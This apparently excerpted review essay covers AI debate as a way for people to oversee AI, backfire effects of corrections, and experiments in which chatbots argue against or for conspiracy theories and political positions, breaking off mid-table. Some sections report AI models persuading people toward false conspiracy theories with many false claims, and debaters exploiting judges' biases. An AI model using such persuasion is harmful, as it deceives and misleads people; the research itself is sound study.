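Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the refutation may rest on facts that the judge rejects. A debater with a weak case has more reason to exploit judges' biases.

A debate can also be too hard to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters arguing over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters can narrow their dispute to a single step, but the judge may still be unable to tell whether that step is valid. People who read a debate on supersonic flight could use what they knew about Concorde, but in many technical disputes they would have nothing so familiar to draw on.

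Debate is also harder to use when a conclusion depends on many pieces of evidence. A debate follows one disputed point to the end, which works for a question like how many primes there are below a million. But the decision to leave a job depends on savings, prospects, family and temperament together, and a debater could win the argument about savings while being wrong about the decision. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they aren't sure that this works when the pieces of evidence can't simply be added up.

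Both debaters may also be ignorant of the same thing. Khan and colleagues, in their human trials, had a model debate a copy of itself, as did Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues. A debater can only expose an error that it recognizes, so two copies with the same false belief may never question it. Using different models might help, though they may have learned the same mistakes from similar text. These experiments can't show how much this matters, because the researchers chose questions with known answers and always had one debater defend the correct answer.

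For real questions, often both proposed answers are wrong or no one can establish the right one. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. But in the experiments on COVID-19 and unfamiliar technologies, judges had to pick one of two answers, so no debater could win by arguing that the evidence was too weak to decide. Establishing that the evidence is too weak may be the most useful thing a debater could do for someone weighing a career change.

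## Survey experiments on whether corrections backfire

People often avoid contradicting someone because they expect it to make that person more convinced. If it generally did, anyone who asked an AI for objections to test a view would risk becoming more convinced of it. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies that did not involve AI and looked at political and scientific beliefs.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) traces the idea of backlash to 1944, when Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues noted "several boomerangs upon people who resented what they read or heard." The idea later became influential mainly through a 1979 experiment on the death penalty and a 2010 paper on political news.

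### Biased assimilation

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. Students tended to find the evidence for their own side more convincing, which psychologists call biased assimilation. By the end, both groups reported, on average, that their original views had grown stronger.

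Biased assimilation can move people's beliefs further apart without backfire. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty puts the odds that it deters crime at 3 to 1. She doubles her odds after a study that finds deterrence but divides them by only 1.2 after a study that finds none, so she finishes at 5 to 1. An opponent who starts at 1 to 3 and gives the second study the greater weight, by the same factors, finishes at 1 to 5. They end further apart, although each moved in the direction of the evidence after every study. Backfire would require the unwelcome study, on its own, to make the supporter more confident that the death penalty deters crime.

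The 1979 result also depends on students' own reports of how they had changed. A student who would have rated her support at 6 out of 7 both before and after the experiment could sincerely report feeling more convinced. Every student read the same mixed evidence, so the study had no comparison group to show how students would have answered without it.

Guess and Coppock reused the 1979 materials in an experiment that avoided both problems. They randomly assigned two research reports to each of 686 people with clear views on the death penalty (the corrected count from the paper's *Errata*). Each report suggested that the death penalty reduces crime, suggested that it increases crime, or was inconclusive. The researchers then compared people's ratings after reading. Both supporters and opponents who read two favorable reports rated the death penalty's effect on crime about one point higher,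 on a seven-point scale, than those who read two unfavorable ones.

The researchers also gave some people one report on each side, as in 1979. Compared with people who read two inconclusive reports, supporters' belief in deterrence was 0.28 points higher and opponents' was 0.30 points higher, though only the opponents' difference was statistically significant. If anything, the mixed evidence moved both sides in the same direction, so it did not drive them apart.

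### The 2010 experiments on political news

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) asked undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read mock news articles containing a misleading claim by a politician. Some students were randomly assigned articles that also included a correction. The students then rated their agreement with the claim on a five-point scale. The first round, in 2005, had 130 students, and the second, in 2006, had 197.

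| Claim | Students most inclined to believe it | Effect of the correction on them |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion (2005) | 33 conservatives | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% |
| The same claim in simpler words (2006) | Conservatives | Belief fell |
| President Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue (2006) | 60 conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
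| President Bush banned stem cell research (2006) | Liberals | No significant change |

The two increases are the famous backfire effects. Among the other students, agreement with the claim about Iraq's weapons fell from 22% to 13%, and agreement with the claim about tax cuts fell from 31% to 28%. Another experiment, on a claim in a Michael Moore film, produced no significant results.

Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people who argue vigorously against unwelcome information can end up with more points supporting their own view than they had before. This resembles the bolstering that Nemeth saw when people faced a devil's advocate, except that here the new points would also push their belief further from the evidence. Distrust of the media seemed a poor explanation for the backfire, because students who distrusted the article could have ignored the correction. In 2006, attributing the article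 to the *New York Times* or to Fox News also made no detectable difference.

The results are based on very few people. The 33 conservatives were divided between two groups, so about four students answering differently would account for the rise from 32% to 64%.

The wording of the 2005 question may also have contributed. It asked students whether they agreed that Iraq had the weapons but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. A student who assumed that the troops had found weapons had a reason to disagree. After learning that they had found none, he might conclude that Saddam had hidden them, and so agree. He would have accepted part of the correction but would still be wrong, because it also said that Iraq had no stockpiles before the invasion.

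When the researchers used a simpler question in 2006, the correction worked. They could not tell whether the wording was responsible, because by then the Bush administration had also moved away from the claim and conservatives cared less about the war. The correction did not work for conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, but there were only eight of them.

### Larger tests

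In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, correcting politicians' claims on 52 issues that they chose because backfire seemed likely. None of the corrections backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Poynter (2016) reported on an earlier version of the study, which covered 36 topics and found one backfire, on Iraq's weapons.

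Guess and Coppock looked for backfire in opinions as well as factual beliefs. They surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control in June 2016, soon after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Evidence for or against gun control barely changed the policies people preferred. However, in an analysis the researchers had not registered in advance, supporters of gun control who saw evidence against it became 7 to 8 percentage points less likely to favor stricter laws.

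In another experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos against it wanted a minimum about $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who saw one video from each side. Two videos in favor raised the minimum that opponents wanted by about 60 cents, though this effect was only marginally significant.

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence. The exception was for the policies that supporters of gun control preferred after seeing evidence against it, and that estimate was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

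Researchers have also worried that a correction might spread a myth by repeating it. Shaping Tomorrow's World quotes earlier advice to leave the myth out, so that a doctor would say "vaccinations save many lives" instead of denying that they cause autism. Later experiments did not find this harm. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it, even after a week's delay, when people could have forgotten the correction but remembered the myth. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Cook and BaerbelW, 2020) advises communicators not to hold back corrections for fear that they will backfire.

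Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, agrees with his critics that backfire effects are rare. He counts them in two of his five original experiments with Reifler and, based on later evidence, calls them "extremely rare in practice." In an experiment Nyhan and Reifler ran with Wood and Porter, correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, whichever presidential candidate they supported.

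### How an unreliable question can imitate backfire

Suppose 1,000 people share a settled view of a false claim, which they would put at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 if they could answer perfectly. When they are asked a single vague question about it, a quarter answer 2, half answer 4 and a quarter answer 6, depending on their mood and how they read the question. They all then read a correction that lowers their settled view to 3. When they answer the question again, random errors of the same size produce answers of 1, 3 and 5.

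| First answer | People | Average second answer after a correction | Average second answer without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 500 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 250 | 3 | 4 |

The correction lowered belief by one point in every row. Among the 250 people who first answered 2, the average rose to 3, but it would have risen to 4 without the correction. A researcher without a control group would see only the rise and might conclude that the correction backfired among skeptics.

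This is regression to the mean. People with extreme first answers tend to give less extreme ones the next time, because chance helped make the first answers extreme. Real people's settled views differ, so the effect is weaker than in this example. Averaging answers to several questions reduces it further. With four questions whose errors are independent, the typical error of the average is half that of a single answer.

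Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, reviewed the published experiments and found that 81% of reported backfires came from single-question measures. Backfire appeared on 37% of single-question measures and 8% of measures with several questions. The two sets of experiments may differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that poor measurement produced the reported backfires.

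A vaccine experiment in their review shows the problem more directly. Zachary Horne and colleagues measured the attitudes of 315 adults before and after they read a correction or other material. The people whose attitudes appeared to backfire were those who had started out most favorable to vaccines. They had no obvious reason to resist pro-vaccine information, and the researchers attributed the result to regression to the mean.

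Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested the explanation with 21 false claims, such as that the British spread Marmite is mainly meat. In their first experiment, 388 people rated their belief in each claim from 0 to 10 and rated it again three weeks later. Half of them read a correction after their first rating. On the average claim, belief rose by at least two points for 12.7% of the people who had read the correction and 24.0% of those who had not. Without the control group, the increases among people who had read the correction would have looked like backfire.

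The researchers recruited those two groups at different times, but a second experiment that randomly assigned 532 people gave a similar result. Repetition probably explains part of the rise in the control groups, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. To allow for this, the researchers also compared ratings after a correction with the control group's *first* ratings, and the corrected group's belief was still clearly lower.

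Apparent backfire was more common on claims that people rated inconsistently when they saw no correction. The correlation between a claim's reliability and its backfire rate was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Backfire was not more common on claims that people considered important or already believed strongly, as it should have been if they were defending their worldview. An inconsistent rating doesn't always mean that the question was bad, since some people may have had no settled opinion about a topic such as Marmite.

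Regression to the mean can't explain Nyhan and Reifler's backfires, because their experiments had a control group and measured beliefs only once. But noisy answers also make differences between small groups vary more by chance. Nyhan and Reifler deliberately left out a first rating to avoid tying students to their initial answers, so they could not check whether the conservatives who read the correction already believed the claim more than those who didn't read it.

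### Discounting, unchanged attitudes and decay

A person can keep their original position even when a correction hasn't backfired. They may discount the correction, or they may accept it and still keep or return to their original position. Suppose the woman who wants to join a startup thinks her savings would last eight months, and a friend shows her they would last four. If she accepts this but still wants to leave, she has changed her belief but not her attitude. If she says four months today and seven next month, the effect of the correction has decayed.

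In Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment, the evidence changed beliefs more than attitudes. Among opponents of the death penalty, reading two favorable reports instead of two unfavorable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point but support for the death penalty by only 0.23 points. This may be reasonable, since someone who thinks executions are morally wrong need not change her mind if she learns that they reduce crime. Among supporters, the same difference in evidence changed support by 0.68 points. Nyhan notes that people who accept an unwelcome fact may also interpret it in a way that protects their politics, for example by changing whom they blame for it.

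A successful correction can look like a failure if its effect fades before researchers measure it. In April 2011, Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born outside the United States. Belief that he was born in the United States rose at once, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. A pollster who asked only before April 2011 and in 2012 would have seen no change and might have concluded that people ignored the evidence.

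Nyhan thinks false beliefs persist less because corrections backfire than because corrections wear off or don't reach the right people, and because politicians and the media repeat false claims. Before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Corrections don't always wear off quickly, though; in the 2022 experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, they still worked after three weeks.

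### A month of opposing views on Twitter

The strongest evidence that exposure to opposing views can harden political opinions comes from a field experiment, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). The researchers surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. Each day the account shared 24 messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other side. The researchers measured political views before and after with ten policy questions, and analyzed answers from 697 Democrats and 542 Republicans.

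Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than Republicans who did not (p = 0.008). Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. The study had a control group, a ten-question measure and a preregistered prediction of backfire, so its result is harder to attribute to poor measurement than the 2010 backfires.

Bail and colleagues also estimate an effect of 0.60 points among the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the messages. This figure is probably too high because the method attributes the whole effect to those 53 people, while others who followed the account less closely also saw the messages and may have reacted to them.

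The messages came from prominent political opponents and were not corrections. The study measured policy opinions, so a Republican could have become more conservative without becoming more wrong about any fact. Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift. Participants may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the elites who wrote the messages, rather than to opposing arguments. A month of posts by rival politicians differs in most of these respects from a friend's doubts about a business plan.

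### Where backfire remains possible

Average effects can hide backfire in a minority. Guess and Coppock point out that researchers can show backfire occurs but can't show that it never does. They also checked whether opinions became more spread out, as they would if some people moved the wrong way. In the minimum wage experiment, opinions were more spread out among people who watched one particular pair of opposing videos than among those who watched neutral ones. This could mean that the videos backfired for a few people, or just that they persuaded some people more than others.

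Researchers have reported backfire in many subgroups, including politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin and Republicans with a strong interest in politics. But the subgroups differ from study to study, and someone who tests enough of them will find some effects by chance. Swire-Thompson and colleagues conclude in their review that no group has shown backfire consistently enough to justify withholding corrections from it.

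Information can also have unwanted effects beyond the belief it addresses. In a 2014 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, people with unfavorable attitudes to vaccines said they were less likely to vaccinate after reading a correction. Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar effect in 2015, but Kathryn Haglin later used the same methods and found none.

*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) reports small side effects from short videos that teach people to recognize manipulation. Some viewers became less confident that they could detect it, or worse at recognizing content that was not manipulative. The videos were advance warnings rather than corrections, so these results don't show people holding on to a false belief after someone challenged it.

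People can also accept a correction but distrust it or think less of its source. Nyhan cites experiments in which people updated their factual beliefs but said they distrusted the information. In Atamer and colleagues' experiment, participants thought an AI that disagreed with them was less worth consulting. A researcher who measures only beliefs would see the correction as a complete success, even if people are less willing to listen to the next one.

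## Experiments in which an AI argues against a held belief

In most survey experiments on corrections, everyone reads the same few sentences. If the way one building collapsed convinced someone that the American government planned the attacks of September 11, 2001, a correction that never mentions the building may not change their mind. A chatbot can ask for their reasons and respond to them.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether an AI could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories by arguing with them. Many psychologists had thought that evidence would do little to change these people's minds, because the theories satisfy a need for certainty or control. Later experiments on AI and conspiracy theories mostly copy this study's design.

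### The founding study

Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated their statement above 50. They gave the model each person's rating, used the person's reasons as the opening message of the conversation, and told the model to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. Three rounds of messages took about eight minutes. A control group had a similar conversation with the AI about a neutral topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

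People who argued with the AI lost 16.8 more points of belief than the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 more in the second. In both, they lost about a fifth of their initial belief. In the first experiment, 27% of them finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most therefore still thought their theory was probably true.

The researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no detectable return to the old belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original level of belief, the average effect would have been 12.7 points. The conversations also reduced belief, though by less (5.8 points), among people who said their theory was extremely important to how they saw the world.

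In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, alerted readers to problems with the data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has ratings from before and after the conversation for 2,044 people, down from the 2,190 first reported, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original article, so the corrected ones may differ slightly. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

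### Facts, labels and warnings

*Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the conversation, most of which reduced belief. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues cite it in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* as evidence that the facts the AI supplies are the main cause of the effect. In the founding study, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

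Appealing to people's values seems to add little. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI discuss the 2020 election with Republicans who believed it was fraudulent. Across two experiments with 1,802 people, the AI checked their claims and built its case around either information or their values. Both versions reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and the two versions did not differ significantly.

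People might also change their minds because they think a machine is impartial. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this with 955 people by telling some of them that the AI was a human expert. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs under either label. But people have some reason to trust a source with either label.

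A label does make an AI less persuasive when it suggests a motive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of them first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. ChatGPT then argued against the belief for three rounds. Agreement with the belief fell by 0.86 points on a five-step scale among people who were warned, 28% less than the 1.20-point fall among people who were not. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 22% with the warning and 34% without it.

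The warning may have weakened persuasion by more than 28%. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so the researchers could not subtract regression to the mean. If regression to the mean accounted for 0.3 points of the change in each group, the warning removed about 38% of the remaining effect.

Warned participants wrote and argued more, much as people facing a human devil's advocate came up with more defenses of their own position. On average, the warned participants still moved toward the AI's view. They had reason to discount a source they thought was biased, but no good evidence of how biased their own conversation with it was.

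### Antisemitic theories and recent events

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a hard test because they are centuries old and bound up with prejudice. Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories. One group argued with an AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about their belief, and another had an unrelated chat. A third group, new to this design, only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterargument. Arguing with the AI lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points compared with the statement. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, the statement should have worked about as well as the argument.

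Of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, 60% came from one person each, so it would be hard to write a leaflet that answered people's reasons as the AI did.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied events so recent that the AI had little evidence to use. They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, and another a week after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025. Some participants argued with a Google Gemini model. Others read a sheet of 15 sourced facts about the event or chatted about cats and dogs.

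| Theories discussed | Fall in belief compared with an unrelated chat | Fall compared with a simpler correction |
|---|---|---|
| Any theory the person believed (founding study) | 16.8 and 12.3 points | Not tested |
| Antisemitic theories (1,224 people) | 13.1 points | 9.3 points (bare statement) |
| Attempt on Trump's life (472 people) | 7.0 points | 5.6 points (fact sheet) |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk (1,042 people) | 7.5 points | 6.5 points (fact sheet) |

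The fact sheet lowered belief by only about one point more than the chat about pets. It was an imperfect comparison for the seven-minute argument, because it can't respond to people's reasons and probably holds their attention for less time.

The AI relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, because so little was known about the man who shot at Trump. It more often urged caution, asked what would count as evidence or recommended credible sources. The effect was roughly half as large as in the founding study. The shortage of evidence may be the reason, but the models and participants also differed. The AI could also be badly wrong about recent news. In 34 cases in the Kirk experiment, it claimed that Kirk had not been murdered.

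Several other results were weak or null. Arguing with the AI did not significantly raise trust in the official account of the attempt on Trump's life, though hardly any official account existed yet. It did not change support for political violence after Kirk's death, but that support was already low. In the antisemitism experiment, it did not significantly improve attitudes toward Jews among all 1,224 people (0.95 points, p = 0.2), though attitudes improved by 7.3 points among the 266 who started out unfavorable.

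The evidence that these conversations make people more skeptical of later conspiracy theories is inconsistent. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, 270 believers answered questions about a second attempt. Those who had argued with the AI had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth, but the researchers had not preregistered that study. In their preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, 872 people answered questions about a church shooting, and the earlier conversation had made no detectable difference (0.5 points, p = 0.75). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

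In the antisemitism experiment, average belief among people who argued with the AI fell from 82.3 to 67.4. A month later it was 70.3, so 80% of the drop remained. But belief in the control group had also fallen by then, so Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect was left.

### Political opinions and the supply of facts

Political opinions, unlike conspiracy theories, often can't be settled by facts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models told to argue for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Across the versions tested, participants' opinions moved toward the AI's side by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people who had no such conversation. A month after conversations with GPT-4o,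 between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In the two studies in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither interactive messages nor messages customized to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues could detect much smaller differences, and they too found that personalization added only about 0.4 points. Their personalized models were given people's stated reasons in advance, which may have helped so little because people could tell any of the models their reasons during the conversation.

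The researchers also gave the models different strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended, appealing to the listener's moral values and inviting people to talk through their own experiences, were less persuasive than the basic instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

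When the AIs made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

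The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The false claims may appear because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

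People's votes are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that support shifted by two to three points on a 100-point scale in the American experiment, which had more than 2,300 participants. This shift is larger than political advertising usually produces, and they report that about a third of it remained a month later. The chatbots mainly persuaded people who had opposed the candidate.

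Telling chatbots to avoid facts made them less persuasive in some of these elections but not all. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts. The instruction made no significant difference for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for voting intentions in Poland. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more of these claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful.

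### When the AI argues for the conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so people who came to believe their theory nearly always became less accurate.

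| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

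The AI could raise belief about as well as it could lower it, except when the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. People who talked with the version without safeguards found its arguments stronger, its information newer, and the AI itself less adversarial when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. Claude promoted theories at least as well as Gemini, with less than half the share of false claims, which again suggests that extra falsehoods add little to persuasion.

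Instructing the AI to be accurate cut its effect when promoting the theory by about two thirds but barely changed its effect when opposing it. This was partly because the AI failed to make the case in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, often arguing against the theory after laying out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

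GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. When it was told to strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory, they ended up 14 points less convinced. Developers can evidently build a persuasive model that resists promoting conspiracy theories, but the other three companies' models mostly complied.

The damage was reversible, at least when the correction came immediately. The researchers told people that the AI had misled them and used a second conversation to correct its false claims. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded model, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Nobody knows how many people would recover if they were corrected weeks later or not at all.

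### Whether argument hardens beliefs

These experiments largely support the view that backfire is rare. On average, people moved toward the AI's side even on topics where researchers had expected resistance, and even after a warning that the AI favored the other party. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people who had initially disagreed with the AI's position moved 15.2 points, more than the average. In the founding study, the researchers searched statistically for groups that responded differently and found none in which belief rose. The estimated falls ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points.

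Even when an AI reduces belief on average, a few people can become more convinced, and people who dislike being argued with can quit. In the experiment on the assassination attempt on Trump, 32 people quit after starting a conversation about their theory, compared with three who were chatting about pets and none who were reading the fact sheet. The researchers counted the quitters' beliefs as unchanged. Under a less favorable assumption about those who quit, the AI still reduced people's belief in their theory more than the unrelated chat did, but its advantage over the fact sheet was no longer certain.

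Participants also faced little social pressure. They were anonymous, nobody they knew was watching, and the chatbots were usually polite. Someone who has defended a view in front of colleagues has more to lose by giving it up.

### Whether a changed mind shows better reasoning

Changing one's mind after talking to an AI is not a sign of good reasoning if the change is equally likely to follow good and bad arguments. In the founding study, participants gave up some of their belief in dubious theories after hearing accurate facts, which seems to suggest that they reasoned well. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used much the same method to move people toward false theories.

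If a coin flip decided which side the AI took, half of the people talking to the unsafeguarded GPT-4o would move 13.6 points toward the theory and half would move 12.1 points away, so average belief would rise by less than a point. Many people would change their minds, but the group would be no more accurate. With GPT-4o instructed to be accurate, average belief would fall by about 3 points. This improvement comes from what the AI would argue, and only partly from people's ability to judge it.

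People were somewhat sensitive to the truth. With the unsafeguarded model, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When GPT-4o kept to accurate claims and did argue its assigned side, the case against was more persuasive by about 3 points (p = 0.045), though the researchers had not planned this comparison. True facts that favor a false theory are harder to find, so people should respond less to them, and they did. But this sensitivity was small compared with the total movement.

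People were also more careful about what they would post. In the experiment with the four newer models, 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in favor of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points with any model. People may not commit firmly to a new belief until they have to endorse it publicly.

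Someone who moves toward a falsehood hasn't necessarily reasoned badly, since she may have had good reason to trust the source. Researchers need to measure how much further people move when an AI argues for the truth than when the same AI argues for a falsehood. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with undergraduates, arguments for the truth moved people no further than arguments for a falsehood.

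### From assigned persuasion to requested critique

Participants in these experiments signed up for a paid survey and were then met with an AI that tried to persuade them, while the woman with the startup plan asked for objections. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside experiments can choose whether to talk to a persuasive AI at all, and Rabb and colleagues consider getting believers to talk to one a central obstacle. Someone who asks for criticism has already chosen to have that conversation, and may be more willing to change her mind than the average participant. But she also knows that she told the chatbot which side to take, which gives her a reason to discount what it writes. The experiments don't show which of these matters more.

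A bigger difference is how often the persuader is right. An AI that argues against conspiracy theories is nearly always right, so almost any change in belief it causes is an improvement. An AI that argues against people's plans is right less often. If a chatbot lowered everyone's confidence in their plans by 12 points, people who had been 12 points overconfident would become better calibrated, but people who had judged their plans correctly would become underconfident. Neither group would get better at telling good plans from bad ones.

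The AI also has less information about a private plan. Its training data includes nothing about this startup, whereas it covers the September 11 attacks at length. The closest comparison is the experiments on recent events, in which the AI resorted to urging caution and asking what the evidence was. That may be good advice, but it isn't specific to the plan.

Even if the woman's belief fell by 17 points, as much as in the founding study, it would only drop from 80% to 63%, and she would probably still take the job. She might negotiate harder or save for longer first, but a belief rating wouldn't show that.

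The instruction to be accurate would be the easiest part of this research for her to use. She could ask the chatbot to object only where the facts support it, and to concede if the plan holds up. A similar instruction sometimes led GPT-4o to abandon the side it was supposed to argue about conspiracy theories, but it had a large public record to check those theories against. If her description is the chatbot's only information about the plan, it may have no facts that would make it stop objecting.

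## AI critique of plans and professional work

In most experiments on AI critique, people answer a researcher's question and the AI challenges their answer. At work, people more often want criticism of something they have made, such as a design, a report or a treatment plan. Someone who accepts an objection to her design still has to work out what to change, and the change may make the design worse. Counting revisions therefore shows only that people responded. To find out whether the work improved, researchers need someone to judge it, preferably without knowing who received the critique.

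### Shortlists and design proposals

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested "provocations", an AI's short criticisms of its own suggestions. Participants used a spreadsheet to shortlist either charities to fund or bad films for a family movie night. An AI suggested factors for ranking the options, such as how specific a charity's proposal was. Half of the 24 participants also saw a provocation beside each factor, such as a warning that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

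The researchers concluded from interviews and what people said while they worked that provocations can prompt critical thinking. Their numerical measures did not confirm this, as provocations had no significant effect on how often people reflected aloud, how they rated their own reflection or how much they trusted the AI. Shortlists varied more from person to person with provocations, but this difference could be due to chance. With 12 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only very large effects.

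Nobody can say whether the shortlists improved, because the researchers told participants there was no correct solution. Like the questions Ghosh and colleagues tested, the provocations criticized the AI's ideas rather than the participants' own.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* tested AI critique of people's own ideas. The researchers asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reflected on their work unaided, 15 followed written prompts about conflicts among the people affected, and 15 received objections from an AI agent, written from the perspectives of people such as city staff or older residents. The agent posted four objections, let the student mark which were useful, and then posted four more.

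| Average per student in the second draft | Unaided reflection | Written prompts | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
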